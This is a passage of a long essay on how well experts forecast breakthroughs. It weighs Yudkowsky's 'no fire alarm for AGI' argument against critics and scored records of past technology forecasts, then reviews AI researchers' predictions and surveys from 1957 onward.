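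In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee forecast the date of the atomic bomb well, more than three years ahead. This also limits the argument's first step, Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone can confidently time a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. When the committee made its forecast, fission was known and the remaining work was mostly engineering, whereas Wright and Fermi made their remarks while they still lacked a measurement or discovery they needed. How well their cases fit AGI therefore depends on whether AGI still needs a discovery, and AI researchers disagree about that.

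For the third step, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, panelists tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs at the time scored 50 to 60%.

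A program reached about 70% within months, but the forecast held, because the best scores were still around 70% when the two years ended. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported about 90% later in 2019. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He thought that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have a ready list of things that will be impossible in two. This criticism is a little unfair, because he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, and naming it requires knowing exactly where the limit of what can be done lies. A physicist in 1950 could have been sure that no fusion power station would open by 1952 without knowing what the next experiment would find.

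### The same cases in later books

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020). 80,000 Hours' interview page about the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, quotes Fermi's "remote possibility" alongside Wright's estimate of fifty years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019). Human Journey's summary of the book, also titled *Human Compatible*, quotes the lesson he draws, that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy".

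Russell also has an argument that does not depend on past surprises. In his analogy, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receive an out-of-office reply. Yudkowsky's essay also uses a version of this analogy. If it is sound, and there is useful work to do now, people should start preparing even if AGI is reliably thirty years away. Past surprises would then affect only how urgent that work is.

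Yudkowsky returned to Fermi in 2025, in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, concludes that even a great expert's first intuitions can be a bad guide to drastic change. It rejects the broader claim that we should worry about every remote possibility that could kill us, since some are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time.

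### People in a smoky room

The fifth step, about fear of looking foolish, rests on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a vent.

| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 reported the smoke |
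| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 reported it |
| Three ordinary students | Somebody reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

Someone reported in only 38% of the groups of three. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting as a student alone, someone would have reported in about 98% of those groups (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky. Latané and Darley leaned towards the explanation that each student saw the others staying calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because groups would sit still under either one. The difference matters for AI because clearer evidence should help people who have misread the danger, but may not help people who are afraid of looking panicky.

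Later research confirms that other people's presence holds us back, though less than the smoky-room experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, having others present modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. In one experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants watched a man begin to threaten a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those watching alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. The comparison with AI is loose, because these people were deciding whether to help a stranger rather than whether to save themselves, but it suggests that the presence of others holds people back less when a danger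 is plain.

Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested the fire alarm metaphor literally by setting off a real alarm. In a real laboratory room, 17 of 25 people left when they were alone. Only 3 of 25 left when someone beside them glanced at the alarm and carried on working, and 23 of 25 left when the person beside them walked out. The pattern was the same but weaker in a virtual copy of the room. So a calm neighbour still influenced people when a real alarm sounded, and one person leaving had a large effect.

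All these experiments lasted minutes and mostly involved strangers who hardly spoke, whereas people have argued about AI in public for years, and many have money or reputations at stake. Experts may also be less suggestible than students. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a 2015 review, mentions a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what others thought. The smoke in the 1968 experiment was harmless, though the students who stayed had no good way of knowing that. The experiments are a good reason not to treat other people's calm as proof of safety, but they are not evidence that AGI is near, or that researchers who seem calm about it are secretly embarrassed.

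### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm or are waiting for one. People often ignore real fire alarms. She cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been oddly unwilling to leave their meals. She isn't sure how far social awkwardness explains the deaths.

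She thinks alarms, when they do work, work for more ordinary reasons. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories someone in authority insists that everyone leave. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides a hunch. Several of these effects can work gradually, without a single moment when everyone agrees.

Grace argues that concern usually builds gradually. A few people worry, somebody investigates, others find the results persuasive, and speaking up becomes less embarrassing. Her examples are the ozone layer and recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms). Some scientists opposed those worried about recombinant DNA to the end, but researchers still met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. She therefore rejects the inference from "there will be no alarm" to "act now, because you'll never know more than you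 do today". In her view, people should keep reading the evidence and correct for a bias towards calm.

Yudkowsky's own response to evidence supports her here, because it suggests that one person can learn from a sign that doesn't change other people's minds. He learned little about AGI when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its methods worked only for chess. He changed his mind more when AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, because its methods were more general.

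Grace's examples are selected too. She chose dangers that people eventually took seriously, and a list of dangers that they ignored until too late would look much worse. She admits that the gradual process is not obviously adequate for AI. Her most practical suggestion is to build fire alarms. Institutions could do this by deciding in advance which events will trigger which precautions, and people who write such rules years before an emergency don't look frightened.

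### Four cases chosen by hand

Michael Aird, a researcher on threats to humanity's survival, criticised the historical evidence in 2020. He largely agreed with Yudkowsky and Ord's conclusions, but thought that their cases supported them less clearly than they implied:

- Fermi's ten per cent may have been a sound estimate.
- Wright's fifty years was a passing private remark.
- Rutherford may not have meant what he said, and his dismissal helped to provoke Szilard's idea.
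- The atomic bomb surprised the world partly because governments hid the work, whereas AI research in 2020 was, if anything, worryingly open.

Ord had already put several of these qualifications in his footnotes. Yudkowsky's essay includes fewer, though he admits he lost the source for Fermi's supposed later remark that nuclear power was fifty years away.

Aird's more serious complaint is that the authors seem to have looked for dismissals that failed, or remembered them because they failed. With so many forecasts to choose from, they could have found four failures even if experts were nearly always right. Aird also noticed that different authors kept using the same few cases. They may have read each other, but the repetition could also be a weak sign that clear examples are scarce.

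#### The replies

One reader answered that a sound estimate is of little use if people misunderstand it. Most people who hear "remote" think of a chance far below ten per cent. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reader suggested that the debate would look very different if everyone knew that remarks like this meant ten per cent. Aird agreed in part, but pointed out that bad communication can be fixed by asking for a number, as Rabi did. If the estimate itself is bad, asking for a number only makes the mistake more precise.

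Yudkowsky and Soares are harder on Fermi. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* they ask what physical argument could have justified "Nuts!". They reply to those who offer one that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. They are judging Fermi by how things turned out, since nobody had yet measured the neutrons from fission when he spoke. Also, in Szilard's account, Fermi said "Nuts!" in response to a proposal for secrecy.

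Another reader thought that critics could always find a reason to excuse a failed forecast, and doubted that these cases were more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. That is a fair warning against excusing every miss, but it does not address the problem of selection.

The best defence of the cases came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his own AI forecasts. He argued that hand-picked examples still count if the set they come from is small. If history contains only 100 inventions as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two caught almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of such inventions did so. If there are only twenty, the figure is at least 10%. Because this figure is a minimum, it holds however the examples were chosen. It does depend on who decides which inventions are important, and on whether surprise caused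 by wartime secrecy should count. A minimum of 2 to 10% is enough to justify some preparation for AGI, but not nearly enough to show that experts are usually surprised.

Kokotajlo also expected AI research to become more secretive before AGI arrived, which would make the atomic comparison fit better. He was right about the secrecy. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and details of its training data.

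### Forecasts that alter the outcome

Aird thought Rutherford's mistake less surprising because his speech had helped to bring about the breakthrough it dismissed. A reader replied that this makes technology look less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the speech's effect. If dismissals regularly backfired, experts would be most wrong about the things they ruled out most firmly. Aird accepted some of this, but expected ordinary errors and a little real skill to matter more.

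Rutherford's own forecast probably had little effect on the date, because Szilard's search failed and others found fission without him. Other atomic forecasts probably had more. The MAUD report, which greatly underestimated the cost, helped to persuade the Americans to build a bomb, and Compton's fear of a German bomb strengthened his case for hurrying. Doubt can slow work, as when Szilard couldn't raise money for his experiments.

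Forecasts can affect progress in AI too. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was present when Yudkowsky questioned the panel. Yudkowsky joked that the panellists knew that if they named too easy a task, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. A forecast that AGI is close can also attract funding that brings it closer, while a forecast of disaster may lead governments to slow the work. Such forecasts are hard to score because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

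### The opposite argument, from broken promises

Sceptics also argue from history. AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and missed their dates, so sceptics conclude that today's promises will probably fail too.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has made this case unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and he has scored them every New Year since. Many take the form "no earlier than". For example, he expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. This is better practice than the panel's vague agreement that AGI was far off. But a prediction of that form can't be confirmed until its date arrives, though it can be proved wrong sooner. Brooks also chose his three subjects because he thought people expected too much of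 them. A sceptic should do well on such a list, and would probably do worse on technologies that few people were excited about.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also point out that researchers at each stage of AI have been bad at predicting how far their current methods would take them. That counts against confident forecasts in either direction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they rely more on another precedent, the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric power. They expect AI to transform the economy just as slowly, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Even if they are right, a system that meets some definition of AGI could still arrive early. They reply that AGI is not a useful milestone, since no particular level of ability would bring sudden effects.

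After a series of broken promises, "soon" is weak evidence that a technology is near, but the broken promises don't show that it is far away. If the technology does eventually arrive, one of the promises will have been right, and it may have sounded just like the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky and the sceptics each start from one kind of mistake. Cases from the history of atomic energy, flight and fusion fill in the rest:

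| Forecast | It came soon | It did not come soon |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | Bush in 1942, on the atomic bomb | Bhabha in 1955, on controlled fusion within two decades |
| "Far off" or "never" | Wright in 1901, on flight | Rutherford in 1933, on accelerators as a source of power |

Yudkowsky draws on forecasts like Wright's, while the sceptics draw on forecasts like Bhabha's. Neither side has counted how many "far off" forecasts turned out like Wright's and how many like Rutherford's, which we would need to know to judge how far to trust an expert who makes one.

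### Events since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Yudkowsky's essay had listed things that would convince prominent sceptics in the field that AGI was close, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, says that many people thought ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, and that some regarded its release as a partial fire alarm. It also notes that AI systems passed the tests people had suggested as alarms without most observers concluding that AGI was imminent.

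Opinions did change. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had thought AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but now said 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies publicly asked in June 2024 for protection for those who warn about the technology's dangers.

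The public became more worried as well. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then levelled off at about half. But Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, not how near they thought AGI was.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, continued to dismiss the danger and argued that current methods would not lead to human-level AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Yudkowsky had imagined that sceptics near the end would point out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. By the end of 2026 AI systems could do both, and politicians and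 researchers were still arguing about whether to slow the work down.

So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no single event would produce agreement, but he was less accurate about how people would behave without it. He imagined the heads of major laboratories still mocking fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost complete, though he called the details of that scenario implausibly specific. Instead, several of them signed the extinction statement, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models while experts still disagreed. This is closer to the gradual process that Grace described. Yudkowsky also expected that people would feel able to say "AGI is maybe ten years off" only very shortly before it arrived. Prominent researchers have been saying this since 2023, so either AGI is close or they felt able to say it earlier than he expected.

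## Large collections of old technology forecasts, scored afterwards

A few researchers have scored every forecast they could find in a book, a set of reports or a writer's career. This avoids the main weakness of arguing from Wright or Rutherford, because dull and forgotten forecasts count as much as famous ones.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of no change did about as well as predictions of change. This is close to the count that both sides of the argument about AI lack, and it favours neither side, but predicting no change is not quite the same as calling a particular invention remote.

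### How many came true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts graded each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% passed, meaning their average grade was 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

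Kahn and Wiener thought that they themselves would accept some 90 to 95% of the judgements on their list. Muehlhauser rejects a charitable reading, in which they gave each innovation a chance of perhaps 65 to 90%, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and describes these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or 83%, so the innovations on the first list should have been likelier than that. The book also disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, which makes their confidence harder to determine, but they would have been overconfident even on the charitable reading.

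Muehlhauser then commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covered 16 documents published from 1964 to 2000 by organisations such as the United Nations and NASA. They contained 761 usable forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait, so an event predicted in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The success rate was about 35% overall, 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts.

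Military forecasts seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources, one of them a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields and could give partial credit. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

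The researchers made success easier by leaving out vague forecasts and by counting a technology as achieved if any developed country had tested it, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. One forecast was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. The researchers also made success harder by treating "possible, if the research succeeds" as an unconditional prediction and by scoring the forecasts two years before they fell due.

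Japan has the longest official record. About every five years since 1971, its government has run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions about future technologies, see the group's answers and answer again. The first survey covered more than 600 topics. About twenty years later, an official check found that a little over a quarter had been fully realised and about two-thirds had been at least partly realised.

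| Forecasts | Number | Years ahead | Who judged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list (Albright) | 100 | 33 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Sixteen long-range documents (Mullins) | 435 | 10 or more | Analysts at a consultancy | About 35% |
| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | 20 to 30 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% or more |
| Japan's first Delphi survey | Over 600 | Up to about 30 | Official check | Over a quarter fully, about two-thirds at least partly |

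Forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting safer things, so these figures don't show that military forecasters are twice as good as everyone else. There is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were because, as Muehlhauser says of Kahn and Wiener's, nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation seemed.

### How the marking changes the result

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right about the future, and Arb scored only predictions from their non-fiction. Karnofsky reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

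Clarke, who had accused other people of failures of nerve and imagination, made 325 of the predictions. Arb marked 129 correct, 148 incorrect and 48 ambiguous or near misses. His hit rate depends on what happens to those 48:

- counted as misses: 129 ÷ 325 = 40%;
- left out: 129 ÷ 277 = 47%;
- counted as hits: 177 ÷ 325 = 54%.

The same three rules applied to each writer give:

| Writer | Near misses count as misses | Left out | Count as hits |
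|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 28% | 32% | 39% |

Clarke beats Asimov under the first two rules and loses to him under the third.

Karnofsky uses the middle rule but still ranks Asimov above Clarke, because Asimov's successes were more detailed and less obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but people would be planning a crewed expedition. Of the predictions that Arb rated difficult and could judge right or wrong, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky calls the overall record fine. He was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history, and his case depends on long-range forecasting having some value. But he published the full data, and Arb paid readers who found errors.

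One correction concerned Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. A reader objected and considered the prediction a miss, and Arb changed its rating to ambiguous.

Judges can also be too harsh. Gavin Leech, who helped mark the forecasts, often smirked at claims from the 1950s and then realised that they had come true under different names.

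The scores given to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions vary far more. A widely repeated article credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list the article cited and put the accuracy at 7%. Karnofsky reports that when other people marked the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. These are partly different predictions, but the gap between 86% and 7% is mostly due to differences between the judges.

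Luu also gave other futurists low scores, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. He took these names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, which kept him from choosing only bad ones. Nobody on that list did well, so he added better predictors from memory. His comparison of good and bad methods therefore rests partly on people he already knew had been right. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. That record shows good judgement about bets, but is little help in judging when something new will arrive.

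People tend to score their own forecasts more generously than outsiders do. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that Kurzweil claimed 78%. Hines found it sobering to reread Albright's study, which used an outside panel.

#### Language models as judges

Arb's project, which scored hundreds of predictions by hand, took about eight weeks of work. To try to speed this up, Spicer gave one Asimov article to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. A typical run found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher. The number of predictions GPT-4o found in the same article also varied widely, from 6 to 17.

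Newer models would probably be more consistent. But Spicer measured agreement with Arb and adjusted his instructions to increase it, so a model that matched Arb perfectly would also reproduce Arb's mistakes. Automated marking seems most useful for applying one fixed standard to many authors, so that at least the differences between their results would not come from the judge.

### Too soon or too late

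Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology about as often as they underestimated it. Mullins reached the same conclusion from the later collection.

However, the average timing error includes only events that have happened, and 187 of the 423 events in Mullins's statistical analysis had not. Some of these forecasts concerned quantities such as population or income, where "not yet" means little. But if a 1964 forecast expected an invention by 1985 and it still did not exist in 2018, the forecast was at least 33 years too optimistic. Forecasts of inventions therefore probably err further towards predicting events too soon than the balanced figures suggest.

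The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a Delphi survey in 1964 that supplied nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts. Of the 58 in the analysis, 19 had come true, on average about six years before the date the experts gave, and the other 39 had not happened. The panel was generally too pessimistic about the timing of developments that proved feasible and too optimistic about many of the others.

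#### Experts against guesswork

Four of the forecasting methods that Mullins assessed convincingly beat an uninformed guess, with hit rates from 31% to 49%. Experts succeeded only 17% of the time, against 21% for a guess. Mullins concludes that every method beat the guess, but the statistical analysis tested only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. Experts were not clearly worse, which is not evidence that they were better.

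The guess was also a poor baseline, because the calculation assumed that every event would happen within 59 years, whereas only about a third of the experts' events had happened. Guessing dates for the same events would have succeeded nearer 7% of the time (a third of 21%), which makes the experts' 17% look respectable.

Quantitative trend analysis, which extends measured trends into the future, was the best method and succeeded about half the time. But half of its successes came from a single NASA document, and most of the others from United Nations projections of urban population. The experts in 1964 were predicting when inventions would appear, which is a different task from extending a population curve, so the comparison cannot show that trend analysts would have done better with the experts' questions.

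Fye and colleagues found that experts best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when. In Mullins's data, experts were the worst of the larger groups at predicting whether something would happen. This reversal is a reason not to rely on either ranking, though one old survey is not enough to overturn the earlier result.

#### Longer waits

Evidence is mixed on whether forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. Kott and Perconti report that Fye's group found success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. Mullins's later study found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond twenty. It covered population, energy and other subjects besides technology, which may explain part of the disagreement.

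Both studies used the 30% rule, which allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. Longer forecasts can therefore be off by more years and still have the same success rate as shorter ones. The rule also makes the fall in success rate that Fye's group found more striking, since the long forecasts failed more often despite having more room for error.

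Kott and Perconti also cite two results that are more encouraging. One forecasting project reported average errors of only one to three years for forecasts made ten years ahead, apparently relying on experts' opinions of when a technology had reached 30% adoption. The other study checked 18 thirty-year forecasts about mental health care and found 13 correct. Half of those were predictions that something would *not* happen, and random guessing would have got nine of the 18 right on average.

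Some forecasters keep postponing the date of a predicted breakthrough. According to Luu, Kurzweil expected in 2001 that within about ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, so that people's expected remaining years would stop shrinking. By 2016 he expected this around 2029. His predicted date had moved back by about 18 years, and the breakthrough was now about 13 years away instead of ten. Hit rates measured at a single date don't show this pattern, which also appeared in forecasts of fusion.

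### Computing and other fields

In several of the collections, forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they could not tell why from their data. A volunteer who graded Kurzweil's predictions said in a discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil's forecasts about software were generally much better than those about hardware and biology.

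Albright attributes this to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming cheaper and more capable, each improvement opened up new uses, and the new uses paid for further improvement. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay pointed out that anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that they would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay suspected that the exceptional progress in electronics had misled people about how fast everything else was changing.

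Trends only help forecasters who check what drives them. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by assuming exponential growth nearly everywhere and choosing figures that fitted that assumption. Even for computer chips, Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve, while engineers already expected some of the gains from shrinking transistors to end soon.

The record of computing forecasts is only somewhat encouraging for AI, because the successful forecasts were mostly about what people would do with cheaper machines and faster communication. It is harder to forecast when a program will match some human ability if nobody knows how much computing power that ability needs, or whether more power would be enough.

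### Whether specialists are more optimistic

In a 2004 study of an Austrian Delphi survey, the economist Gunther Tichy found that the experts who rated their own knowledge of a topic highest were more optimistic about the technology than their less specialised colleagues. Tichy thought they were too involved in the work and underestimated the difficulty of turning an idea into a product that people would use.

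This comparison between groups of experts shows that specialists are more optimistic, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are. If a specialist says ten years and a colleague in a neighbouring field says fifteen, the specialist may be biased or may know about recent results. Tichy's explanation, bias, fits the fusion researchers, while knowledge of recent results fits the Wright brothers after 1902.

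Studies disagree about whether expertise makes forecasts more accurate. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the exact subject was unrelated to it. Luu concluded nearly the opposite, that the most accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their field and learned from their mistakes. Wise's result is stronger because he compared a broad set of forecasts from experts and non-experts, whereas Luu picked his predictors from memory. However, the forecasts Wise studied were made before 1940, and some of the specialists were predicting the effects of inventions, which he found harder than predicting the inventions themselves.

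### Few real breakthroughs

Most of the forecasts in these collections are about developments such as bigger cities, cheaper communication, more unmanned vehicles or wider uses for lasers. Few concern the nearness of a breakthrough such as a chain reaction or a first flight, so a hit rate of 35% or 45% across a whole collection should not be used as the chance that a particular breakthrough will come on time.

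Lists of predictions also miss the inventions that nobody thought to predict. If someone in 1930 had listed 100 likely innovations for the next fifteen years, the list would not have included fission, and a judge in 1945 could have scored every item without noticing the omission. The scores therefore measure how often people were right about what they had imagined, but give much less information about how often something important surprised them.

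Even the items that people did predict can be hard to interpret because the wording is vague. RAND's experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions also lacked dates, and Arb usually assigned them the average waiting time from the same author's dated predictions. These estimates are good enough for checking whether something ever happened, but useless for judging whether the author thought it was near.

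Nearly all the forecasters also left out probabilities. Without them, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration, and a cautious "perhaps by 2000" is scored the same as a prediction made with certainty. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that all the large studies it identified had many of these limitations. Even the study that Muehlhauser commissioned to get a better answer was difficult to learn from.

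## What AI researchers have said and answered in surveys, 1957 to 2026

AI researchers have been predicting a machine that matches people, now called AGI, for about seventy years. Since 2011, several surveys have also asked them for probabilities. Nobody can score the forecasts of AGI yet, but the predicted dates have passed for some of the early promises and for many of the smaller milestones in the surveys.

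### Early promises

In November 1957 the American researcher Herbert Simon announced four predictions he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Simon and Newell were insiders who had just built one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic.

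In 1967 the best chess program played like an amateur. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. They had also predicted that a program would both discover and prove a theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old, but people had posed the problem. Critics still disagree about computer music, and most psychologists never wrote their theories as programs.

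Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki that lists dated predictions, includes both this and the British mathematician I. J. Good's forecast that year of an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Neither prediction came true.

According to the same wiki, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 nobody would be able to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In his 1950 paper, he predicted only that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy arguably met that standard in 2014, when it fooled a third of its judges. GPT-4 met it more clearly in 2024, when people in an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen took it for a human 54% of the time. Turing's date was therefore 14 to 24 years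 too early, a much smaller error than Simon's.

### What the quieter researchers thought

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce his results:

| Years from 1972 | Answers |
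|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

These figures make more sense as numbers of people, with five of the 67 not answering. Müller and Bostrom label them as percentages, but they add up to only 62. Either way, the median answer was fifty years, and almost nobody shared the ten-year optimism of 1957. Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT did not match an adult at everything, but if AGI arrives in the next few years, Michie's typical respondent will have been only slightly off.

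Researchers were even more pessimistic in 2006, when they met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that founded the field. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

These polls don't fit the popular saying that AI is always twenty years away. The usual evidence for the saying is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, first published in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned a search for public predictions about AI, which found 257 statements. Armstrong and Sotala took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single best-guess year. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the pattern held for both old and recent predictions. They also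 reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who wrote the reply to Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, found that the claim about experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Her research group, AI Impacts, also removed duplicates from the collection, along with survey averages entered as if they were one person's prediction and statements that weren't about general AI. RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still quotes the claim about experts, although it calls the dataset limited.

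The 15-to-25-year pattern has another weakness, which cleaning the data cannot fix. People who think AI is two centuries away, or impossible, rarely publish a date, so a collection of published dates leaves out most of the people who were at Dartmouth in 2006. "Always twenty years away" may fairly describe the views of researchers who volunteer predictions, but not those of the field as a whole.

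### The large surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people on when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040. But 72 of the 170 respondents came from two conferences on AGI, which drew people who took the idea seriously. The median in that group was 2040, while in the other three groups it was 2048 or 2050.

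Grace and her colleagues avoided this problem in their surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 by writing to everyone who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, or to a random half of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, for which they wrote to 1,634 researchers from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the other two. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals.

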